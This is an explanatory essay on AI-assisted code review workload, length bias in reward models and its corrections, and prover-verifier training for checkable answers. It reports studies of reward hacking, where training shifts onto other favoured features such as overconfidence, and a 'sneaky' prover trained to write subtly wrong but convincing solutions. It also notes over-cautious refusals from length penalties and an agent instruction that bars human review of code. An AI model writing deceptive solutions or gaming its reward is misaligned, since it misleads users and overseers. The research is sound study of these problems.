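In a larger study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others there. Of the 322 people who compared reviewing code now with reviewing it before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it drained them more and 24% disagreed. In a separate set of questions, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said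 less often.

The survey also contradicted some of the interviews. Interviewees described authors who showed less respect for their time, but in the survey more people said that this had become rarer (31%) than more common (22%). Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' heavier loads may explain part of the difference. A study that relied on the interviews alone would have overstated how typical their resentment was. (The survey has its own selection problem, since about 9% of the people invited took part.)

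AI may also have made descriptions fuller without making changes easier to understand. In the survey, 47% said descriptions lacked needed context less often than before, while 20% said more often. But 42% said they spent extra time on poorly explained changes more often than before, and 25% said less often. A description can list everything that changed but omit the author's reasons for wanting the change.

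### Incentives to send the work on

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. They searched for discussions containing the phrase "ai slop", so the posts can't show how common complaints are among programmers generally. One poster said their team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Another complained that colleagues were using reviewers to do their thinking, by giving the AI each reviewer's explanation of what was wrong as its next prompt.

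The pressures behind such work were the most common topic, coming up in 256 of the 978 posts that the researchers assigned to a topic. Posters mentioned contribution charts on GitHub and payments for reported bugs, both of which reward quantity. Baltes and colleagues compare the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, here reviewers' attention, because each person gets the full benefit of using it and bears only part of the harm. Some teams protect reviewers' attention with fixed rules, such as refusing to review more than 500 lines at once.

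They also distinguish slop from error. A text may waste its recipient's time even if nothing in it is false, so a reward based only on accuracy would not account for the wasted time.

### Whether people should be reading at all

Some developers think the remedy is to stop having people review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, AI writes code faster than anyone can read it, so human review slows development.

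Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) mapped this dispute in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, classified a sample of 3,100 with a language model, and identified by hand the causes and effects the writers described. Supporters of automated review said it responds within minutes and catches real defects. Critics said it misses problems that appear only when a system is under load. Agarwal and colleagues treat the effect of automated review on code quality as contested. They also warn that the sources include vendors' sales material and overrepresent outspoken early adopters, so counting opinions wouldn't settle the question.

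Their analysis complicates any attempt to reduce reading time, because what reviewers learn about a system from one change helps them review the next. Skimming saves time today but can make later reviews slower and less reliable. Some of the time in T therefore produces part of the benefit in B, and a company that eliminates review loses that benefit along with the time.

Many of the writers expected human review to become superficial or disappear. But in the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, though, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' code gets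 more independent scrutiny than people's code if that counts as review, and less if it counts as authors checking their own work.

A compromise suggested in some of the articles is to require human approval only for changes that could do serious damage and leave the rest to automated checks. Reviewers would have less to read, but someone would still have to decide which changes are dangerous, and could miss one whose description looks harmless.

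## Taking length out of the score by statistical correction

A developer can estimate how much of a score is associated with the answer's length and subtract that part. Suppose a reward model scores four answers to the same question.

| Answer | Words | Original score | Score predicted from length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 200 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
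| C | 300 | 2.4 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| D | 400 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The straight line that best fits the original scores rises by 0.8 points for every 100 words. The corrected score is the original score minus the line's prediction. B moves from third to first because its original score was high for a 200-word answer. D drops from first to second, and C falls from second to last. The corrected scores have no correlation with length.

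The corrected score is R(y) − f(L), where R(y) is the original score, L is the answer's length and f is the fitted relation between length and score. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), Zeyu Huang and colleagues use a curve for f. At each length, they fit a line mainly to answers of similar length, so the slope can change as answers get longer. Their method, reward calibration, needs only a batch of scores and lengths, so a developer can apply it without retraining the reward model.

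### The earlier methods

In 2023, Shen and colleagues separated length from quality while training the reward model. They trained a large model alongside a small one, and added noise to the small model's input to disrupt the meaning of the text but leave its length detectable. During training, they added the two models' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR_main + ΔR_length)))

Here Δ means A's score minus B's. Adding scores multiplies the odds, which is why the method is called a product of experts. If length alone favours A by 2 to 1 and the large model favours A by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1. When the small model already accounts for a rater's choice, training adjusts the large model less. After training, the developer keeps only the large model.

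ODIN, a 2024 method, uses one reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the raters' choices. Extra terms in the loss push the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and increase the length output's correlation with length. The developer then discards the length output. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested two methods, this kind of separation and balancing the data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both reduced the correlation with length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

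In 2024, Park and colleagues put a correction into the loss for direct preference optimization:

loss = −log σ(Δ + α·(L_chosen − L_rejected))

Δ is the gap between the two answers' implicit scores, σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the length term is 1. Length then accounts for part of the choice, so training raises the chosen answer's probability by less. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and training favours the chosen answer more strongly. Subtracting α per token from the reward gives the same loss, so this method is also a length penalty.

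SimPO, also from 2024, divides by length instead. Its score for an answer is

(β/L)·log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives the whole answer and β is a scaling constant. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and each token makes it more negative. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token answer totals −10 and a 100-token answer totals −50. Dividing by length gives both an average of −0.5. Without the division, a rater's preference for the 100-token answer would require training to lift its total from −50 to above −10, a large push towards long text. But the average includes no charge for reading the other 80 tokens. Length normalisation removes an effect of adding up tokens, and the reader's time never enters the calculation.

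Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects an evaluation. In AlpacaEval, a language model acts as judge and compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Dubois and colleagues, who introduced the correction in 2024, fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

P(model beats reference) = σ(quality term + length term + difficulty term)

They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose the quality term is −0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the difficulty term is zero. The model wins 60% of comparisons, but its corrected win rate is 45%, an estimate of how often it would win if both models wrote equally long answers. Fein and colleagues point out that the regression estimates the adjustment across all prompts, so it may not suit a particular prompt.

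### Newer corrections

The relation between score and length may not be linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small neural network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. On Anthropic's preference data, the fitted curve rose almost steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A correction based on a straight line through such data would deduct too little from answers of around 100 tokens and too much from the longest ones.

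Training then alternates between the two models every eight steps. The reward model's loss is

loss = L_BT + |ρ(R, R̂)|

L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, R̂ is the score predicted from length, and ρ is the correlation between R and R̂. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on test pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. It rose from 56.9% to 65.7% where they had chosen the shorter one, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper attributes the drop to the model no longer using length as a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would get every pair right where raters chose the longer answer. But raters presumably chose some of those answers for their content, and the accuracy figures can't separate these from answers chosen for their length.

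The effect on a trained language model was more encouraging. Its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 when the ordinary reward model supplied the labels. When GPT-4 compared each set with the same reference model's answers, it preferred the shorter answers 67.3% of the time and the longer ones 61.7% of the time. The 80-token difference would save a reader about 15 seconds, though no human readers took part. ODIN and a length penalty shortened answers much less in this test, to averages of 244 and 227 tokens.

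*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang et al., 2025) uses causal regularisation, which adds a penalty when the reward model's internal representations of short and long answers differ too much. The aim is a score that would stay the same if only the length changed. But in practice longer answers usually contain more material, so the penalty could also remove information about content.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, leave the training alone and override a few of the reward model's neurons whenever it scores an answer. They used 500 benchmark items to find neurons whose activity rose or fell with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold text. They then held the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. The comparison between two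 answers becomes

R(A, m*) − R(B, m*)

where m* stands for the medians. In one example, a reward model called FsfairX slightly preferred a long, heavily formatted answer about autumn leaves, which invented a hormone, to a short and correct one. Overriding the neurons reversed the order.

The average effect was much smaller than this example suggests. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, Shinoda and colleagues' method raised FsfairX's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Reward calibration raised it to 86.0% and a length penalty to 85.1%, but each lost 1.7 points where the better answer was longer. The trade-off was worthwhile on this benchmark, where overall accuracy was 90.1% with calibration and 86.8% with Shinoda and colleagues' method, which they emphasise avoids the trade-off. On another benchmark, calibration raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer had the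 plainer style and cut it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer had the more elaborate style, so overall accuracy stayed at about 71%.

They also used FsfairX to label training data for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, then tested the trained model on AlpacaEval.

| Scores used to label the data | Characters per answer | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
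| Length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Reward calibration | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Overridden neurons | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Overriding neurons improved both win rates but would save a reader only about a second per answer. The length penalty would save about 20 seconds, but it lowered the ordinary win rate while raising the length-controlled one. Neither win rate measures whether the omitted text was worth 20 seconds of a reader's time.

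Mechanistic reward shaping, the method that Fein and colleagues propose, removes a direction from the reward model's final internal representation, a list of numbers h. They average h over verbose correct answers to maths questions, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and rescale the difference to a length of one. This gives a direction p, and the corrected representation is

h′ = h − (p·h)p

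In two dimensions, if p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then h′ is (0, 4). The reward model calculates its score from h′. In the controlled maths test, using h′ weakened DeBERTa's preference for verbose answers and reduced the newer models' penalty on them. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the five-point loss the researchers were prepared to accept. However, five points is roughly the spread among the top five models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

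### Correcting across prompts and choosing within them

A correction fitted to answers pooled across many prompts can fix the wrong thing, because training and selection compare answers to the same prompt.

In the earlier example, trivia answers of 5 and 10 words scored 2 and 1, and tax answers of 200 and 300 words scored 5 and 4. The best-fitting line through all four points rises by about 1.06 points per 100 words, and subtracting it from the scores makes the pooled correlation between length and score zero. But the correction also widens the shorter tax answer's lead over the longer one from 1 point to about 2.06. The line slopes upwards only because the tax answers were both longer and higher-scoring than the trivia answers, yet the correction deducts more from the longer tax answer, as if its extra words had raised its score.

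Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they tested reward calibration on the five reward models described earlier. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. On general requests, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On maths questions, the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

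| Reward model | General: unmodified | General: calibration | General: mechanistic | Maths: unmodified | Maths: calibration | Maths: mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
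| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

Calibration increased the size of the within-prompt correlation for three of the five models on general requests and four of the five on maths. On general requests, all three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On maths, every model ended up favouring longer answers. This may be because harder problems need longer solutions and the small Llama model gets more of them wrong, so pooled scores fall with length. Removing that decline would add points to longer answers even among answers to the same question.

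The effects on the selected answers were mixed. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the calibrated models' selections did significantly worse than the unmodified models' selections for two models (win rates of 48.7% and 48.2%) and significantly better for two others (50.4% and 51.2%). For the Allen Institute's model, maths accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and his co-authors caution that the length-controlled win rate can change when answers change length, so small differences in it are weak evidence.

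Mechanistic reward shaping kept the within-prompt correlations closer to zero, probably because its direction here came from the longest and shortest answers to the same prompts. It improved the length-controlled win rate for four models, but the rate for the Allen Institute's model was only 46.2%. Average accuracy on maths rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The comparison needs an independent repeat, because Lamparth and Fein led the work on both the method and the test. They also used calibration at its standard strength, although its inventors had got better results on one benchmark with a stronger setting.

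### Pressure that moves to another feature

Even a correction that removes length within prompts leaves other features for training to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: after a correction for one bias, training pushes the language model towards another feature that the reward model also favours. Their example is the penalised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model whose factual accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The reward was

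R(y) − λ·(number of tokens)/100

and the largest fall came with λ at 8. The deduction has the same form as the fitted line, with a coefficient that the researchers chose instead of estimating.

When asked how likely its answers were to be right, the penalised model gave an average of 84%, up from 80% without the penalty. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at about 61%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. The penalty would save readers 34 tokens per answer, or about six seconds.

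The researchers suggest that because expressions of doubt use tokens and reward models already score them lower, a length penalty makes training more likely to remove them. They didn't test directly whether the trained model's reward had come to depend more on confidence. The gap widened by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence, so the experiment is better evidence that the penalty harmed accuracy than that pressure moved to confidence. It also used one language model and one reward model, and with four runs per setting, the 95% interval for the lower accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. Other researchers who tested a length penalty on different models found over-cautious refusals instead.

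Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect the problem. In their construction, a reward model adds up three features of an answer (length, confidence and real quality), and the correction deletes length. The resulting change in the trained model's real quality is

−c/β

where c is the covariance between length and quality in the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. With β at 1 and c at 0.5, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, so the correction lowers quality by 0.5. With c at −0.5, its longer answers tend to be worse and the correction raises quality by the same amount. The reward model and the test answers are identical in both cases, so the test results are too, even if the tester knows every answer's real quality.

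The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Its definition of substitution is also broad, since it includes any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease. Still, the proof is a reason for developers to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure correctness, length, confidence and excessive agreement with the user in the resulting answers. They should repeat this with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough to establish that a correction removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

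### Why a perfect correction can still choose the wrong answer

Suppose a correction works exactly as intended on the four answers at the start of this section. Suppose also that the original scores measure benefit perfectly and each point is worth 50 cents to any reader. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, reading 100 words at 240 words a minute costs about 21 cents.

| Answer | Benefit | Cost of reading | Net value | Corrected score |
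|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 words | 50.0¢ | 20.8¢ | 29.2¢ | −0.1 |
| B, 200 words | 110.0¢ | 41.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 0.3 |
| C, 300 words | 120.0¢ | 62.5¢ | 57.5¢ | −0.3 |
| D, 400 words | 180.0¢ | 83.3¢ | 96.7¢ | 0.1 |

The correction selects B, but this reader would gain 28 cents more from D. Subtracting the fitted line removes 0.8 points, or 40 cents, per 100 words, which is nearly twice what those words cost to read. The scores in this example contained no bias, so the correction removed only the value of real content that was correlated with length. A reader whose time is worth more than $50.40 an hour would be better off with B, so the correction makes the right choice for that reader, but only by coincidence.

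Correction can also deduct too little. Suppose a reward model ignores length and gives the same score to a 120-word answer and a padded 400-word version of it. The correction leaves the two tied because there is no correlation between length and score to remove. If the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the padded version costs 58 cents more to read.

The two approaches deduct different quantities:

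corrected score = S(y) − b·L(y), with b = Cov(S, L)/Var(L)

net value = B(y) − w·T(y)

The slope b depends on which answers the developer included in the sample. If the developer adds some long, highly informative answers, b can rise, and the correction then deducts more per word from every answer, even though nobody reads more slowly and nobody's time has become more valuable. The calculation of b doesn't include w, the value of the reader's time.

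A developer could use both, by first removing only the credit that a score gives to words without content and then subtracting a penalty for the effort of reading the answer. The first step requires answers that differ in length but not in substance, and the concise and verbose maths solutions that Fein and colleagues used to find their direction nearly meet that requirement. Their method still aims to give both solutions the same score, although a reader who understands the concise one doesn't need the verbose one.

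## Charging for length and rewarding answers that are easy to check

The simplest way to charge for reading effort is to deduct the same amount for every character:

new score = R(y) − λ·(number of characters)

*RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to preference training with openly available data, sets the length penalty λ to 0.001 per character, so adding 1,000 characters (about 167 words) lowers an answer's reward by one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons. With the penalty, that answer only ties if it is 1,000 characters longer than its competitor.

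The guide uses the penalty to choose training data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst became a pair for direct preference optimization. With the penalty, the average answer length on Chat-Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, fell from 656 to 382. If those are tokens, as seems likely, a reader would save about 51 seconds per answer.

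The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the score on Chat-Arena-Hard fell from 29.1 to 22.1. The researchers suspect that Chat-Arena-Hard favours long answers and needs its own length correction. The shorter answers may also have left out important information. Accuracy on school maths fell from 80.7% to 78.8%, while scores on two programming tests rose by a point or two.

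Answers had grown long even though the reward model's scores were only weakly correlated with length, with an average correlation of 0.06 among answers to the same prompt. But the researchers trained in three rounds, using the same reward model each time to pick the best and worst answers, and they report that repeated rounds amplify length bias.

*RLHF Workflow* presents the penalty as a remedy for this bias, so 0.001 looks like a tuning choice rather than an estimate of reading time. Shinoda and colleagues used the same value, and its effect depended on the reward model. In the FsfairX test described earlier, it lowered the Llama model's ordinary win rate by just under 3 percentage points. With a smaller reward model, GRM, it removed 622 characters per answer and lowered the win rate by 7.3 points. A penalty can also make training fail, as it did for Singhal and colleagues on two of their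 three datasets.

### Setting the charge from reading time

The net-value formula gives a way to calculate λ:

λ = (value of the reader's time per second × seconds per character) / value of one point

At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, 1,000 characters take about 42 seconds to read, which costs a reader whose time is worth $30 an hour about 35 cents. λ should then be about 0.0007 points per character if a point of reward is worth 50 cents to that reader, or about 0.0017 if it is worth 20 cents. A developer who sets λ to 0.001 when a point is worth 50 cents is valuing every reader's time at about $43 an hour.

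Developers don't know how much benefit a point of reward represents, because reward models learn how consistently raters choose one answer over another, not how much anyone gains from it. A one-point gap might reflect a mild but widely shared preference for friendlier wording, or it might separate a correct dose from a wrong one. If raters become careless, their choices move closer to an even split and the score gaps shrink, even though the answers are as useful as before. A fixed penalty per character then outweighs larger differences in quality.

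An experimenter could estimate how much a point of reward is worth by paying people to accept the lower-scoring of two answers that take equally long to read. If people want 30 cents to give up a one-point advantage, a point is worth about 30 cents to them. The value would probably differ between a recipe and a tax question, so a developer might need several estimates.

Score gaps can be very small. In the answers about autumn leaves that Shinoda and colleagues tested, FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468, a gap of less than 0.016. A penalty of 0.001 per character cancels that lead once the false answer is 16 characters longer, or about three words. The false answer was hundreds of characters longer, so the true one would score higher after the penalty. The penalty would also favor the shorter answer if it were false.

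The length penalty can also remove useful warnings, for the same reason. "Stop taking it if you get a rash." has 33 characters, so it lowers the score by 0.033 points, as much as 33 characters of filler would. Training favors keeping the warning only if the reward model raises the score by more than that for including it. It may not, because raters aren't harmed when the warning is missing, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

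Character count is also a poor measure of effort. An 80-character web link adds as many characters as about 13 words, but nobody reads a link letter by letter, and in the experiment with Theta, links helped people reject wrong answers. A model can save characters by writing "d/c if rash", which a nurse might understand at once but a patient might have to look up. In Cekini and colleagues' news rewrites, word count and predicted reading time didn't always fall together.

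Penalizing each answer for its length can also push text into later answers. If an assistant gives bare replies and explains them only when asked, each reply receives a small penalty, but the reader has to write a follow-up question and read another answer. Applying the penalty to the whole conversation would avoid this, provided the developer also counted the time the user spends typing.

### An allowance for each required fact

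A flat length penalty treats a question that needs ten facts the same as one that needs a single fact. Evaluators of question-answering systems addressed this problem more than twenty years ago. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a trial with 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". An assessor listed facts about each subject, marked as vital those that any good definition had to include, and then looked for each fact in the systems' answers.

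For every listed fact it contained, an answer earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. That is roughly 20 words, or five seconds of reading. The score combines two quantities:

R = vital facts found / vital facts on the list

P = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, and allowance / length if it is longer

F = (β² + 1)·P·R / (β²·P + R)

R is recall, and P is a proxy for precision, the share of an answer's content that belongs there. A larger β gives recall more weight. Voorhees set β to 5, a value she calls arbitrary.

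She had to use length because assessors couldn't count all the facts in an answer. One answer about the actor Christopher Reeve included the statement that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of a film, and it is hard to say how many facts that contains. Scoring recall alone wouldn't work, since a system could get full marks by returning every document it had.

The assessor listed three vital facts about Reeve: his acting career, his accident and his treatment. The answer included the first two and a non-vital fact about his work as an activist. It therefore had a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters, of which it used only about 170. The table compares it with invented variations. The first column of scores uses a β of 3, the weight used in the later evaluation that Voorhees describes in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

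| Answer | Length | Allowance | P | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vital facts, as written | 170 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The same facts, padded | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| The same facts, padded further | 1,200 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All three vital facts | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Padding an answer to twice its allowance lowers its score by 0.05 or less here, while adding the missing fact raises it by about 0.3. This scoring gives little incentive to drop an important fact to save space, a major advantage over a flat length penalty. But the deduction for padding is so small that an evaluator might not notice it. An analysis of the 2003 results found that, with 50 questions, two systems' average scores had to differ by 0.1 before the difference was reliable at the 95% level.

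The top-ranked system also depends on β. With a β of 5, the top system in the trial wrote answers averaging 936 characters, and assessors had also preferred its answers in an earlier round of overall ratings. When Voorhees gave length more weight, a system that averaged 165 characters ranked first. She suggests that different weights could suit different users.

The 2004 evaluation also described the reader as a native English speaker who reads US newspapers and wants to know more about a name or term they saw in one. Assessors judged which facts were vital to that reader and gave no credit for facts that earlier questions about the same subject had covered. Raters of chat answers seldom get such a specific description of the reader, or a rule that repeated facts earn no credit.

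Some companies now use rubrics as rewards, but criteria that require an answer to include something don't penalize extra text. A developer could add a length allowance that grows with each such criterion the answer meets, and reduce the reward for any text beyond it. The weakness is that non-vital facts also increase the allowance. If each criterion added 100 characters, a model could state a fact that few readers want in 40 and use the other 60 for padding. As with the shortest sufficient answer, someone also has to prepare the list of criteria before training begins.

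### Rating verbosity separately

Some developers ask people to rate verbosity as a separate quality and then subtract it. HelpSteer, described earlier, has a verbosity scale from 0 to 4, and Nvidia's reward models in the HelpSteer2 and Nemotron family combine several rated qualities, with a negative weight on verbosity. In a simplified version with invented weights, the score might be

score = helpfulness + correctness − 0.4 × verbosity

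| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Detailed | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3 | 6.3 |

The brief answer scores higher when the weight on verbosity is 0.4, but at 0.2 it scores 6.8 and the detailed answer scores 6.9. So the ratings alone don't determine how long an answer should be. Someone has to choose the weight, and the weight that best predicts raters' overall choices would reflect little of the reader's time.

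Separate ratings still have an advantage over counting characters, because a rater can recognise that a long answer to a complicated question isn't verbose. But raters who skip the end of an answer can't judge whether it is padded.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a newer Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for one overall preference between two answers, on a scale from −3 to 3, and a short written reason. Some annotators may mention length in their reasons, but length has no separate rating, so developers have less information about how annotators judged it. The answers in the dataset's 40,476 comparisons average 1,695 characters, or about 71 seconds of reading. For programming questions, the instructions also asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. But *RLHF Workflow* warns that a reward model may favour heavily commented code that people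 find useless.

Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair and kept the three that agreed most. If even those differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something. This removes careless ratings, but it may also remove pairs that divided annotators because some wanted a thorough answer and others wanted a quick one. Those pairs would be among the most informative about how much readers value their time.

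### Charges on hidden reasoning

Developers who train reasoning models also try to shorten the text that the models write before they answer. Some of that text is a by-product of the training formula. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training these models, a model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and in the original version training divides the advantage by the answer's length:

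push on each token = advantage / number of tokens

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token's probability with a strength of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this favours long wrong answers. Among correct answers, it favours short ones, because their tokens get a stronger upward push. Dividing each answer's loss by the same constant, instead of by its own length, removes both effects.

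Dividing by length removes a bias towards long text in SimPO, but creates one in GRPO whenever the model's answer is wrong.

Shorter reasoning saves computation, electricity and waiting time, but when the reasoning is hidden, readers don't have less to read unless the visible answer also gets shorter.

Applying the same per-token penalty to hidden reasoning and visible text could harm readers. Cutting a 100-token explanation that a reader needs would raise the reward as much as cutting 100 tokens of reasoning that nobody sees. A model that cuts too much reasoning may also make more mistakes, which readers then have to find. Developers can avoid the first problem by penalizing the two kinds of text separately, basing the penalty for reasoning on the cost of computation and the penalty for visible text on the reader's time.

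### Training for answers that people can check

A developer can reward a model for making its mistakes easy to find, instead of penalizing it for length. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They call a solution legible if a person can see that it is right when it is, and wouldn't accept a similar-looking wrong one.

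They used two language models: a prover that wrote solutions and a verifier that estimated whether they were correct. The verifier's initial training had used roughly a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers told the prover either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which meant writing a wrong solution with a subtle flaw. They subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score and used the result as follows.

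| Solution's score from the verifier | Helpful and correct | Helpful but wrong | Sneaky and wrong | Sneaky but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average by 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked in one round were less likely to work in the next.

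For comparison, they trained a prover only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still often correct. The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the prover trained only for correct answers as when judging less optimised ones.

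With the verifier's score in the reward, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately at the end of training as they had judged the original model's. Over the rounds, they also took less time to reach a correct judgment. But adding the score halved the prover's gain in accuracy compared with training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% with the score and 80% without it.

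That is a large loss for most readers. Out of 100 problems, the helpful prover gets 20 more wrong, and a reader who spots a wrong solution still doesn't have the right one. The trade makes sense where acting on a mistake would be much worse than having no answer, or where the reader can easily ask for another attempt.

Legible solutions weren't especially short. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, given that he is five times as old as Shawna and she is three times as old as Aliya, who is three. The original model solved it in two sentences. After five rounds, the prover restated each relationship before using it, which made its solution roughly three times as long. A length penalty would push towards the two-sentence version. The longer one takes perhaps ten more seconds to read, but a reader can check each step without going back to the question.

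People had more trouble checking the sneaky solutions as training went on. In a late example, the prover multiplies Aliya's age by five to get Shawna's, then multiplies by five again and concludes that the father is 75. The arithmetic is correct, but the first step uses the wrong relationship. The evidence for this trend comes from a ten-person pilot study in which participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The method that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is good at writing deceptive ones, and a developer has to keep that model away from users.

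In the same pilot, the researchers tested solutions from a prover whose reward was the verifier's score, with no separate check on correctness. This is close to ordinary preference training, in which the language model is trained to score well with a reward model. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool over three rounds, but people's judgments didn't clearly improve. So the benefit to readers may depend on rewarding correct answers directly, which requires a known answer to every training problem.

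When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the solutions got worse. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were mostly correct but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They don't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

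All of this evidence comes from one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. The judges also had only 45 seconds, and someone with ten minutes and a pencil might be able to check a solution that the judges could not. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy under a time limit is only one way to measure legibility.

### A separate model for the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write it up. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer.

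| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making answers easier to check barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with a single prover is less convincing because Kim and Lee's version of that prover wrote its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge may explain some of its low score. They also used an older, much weaker model than OpenAI's.

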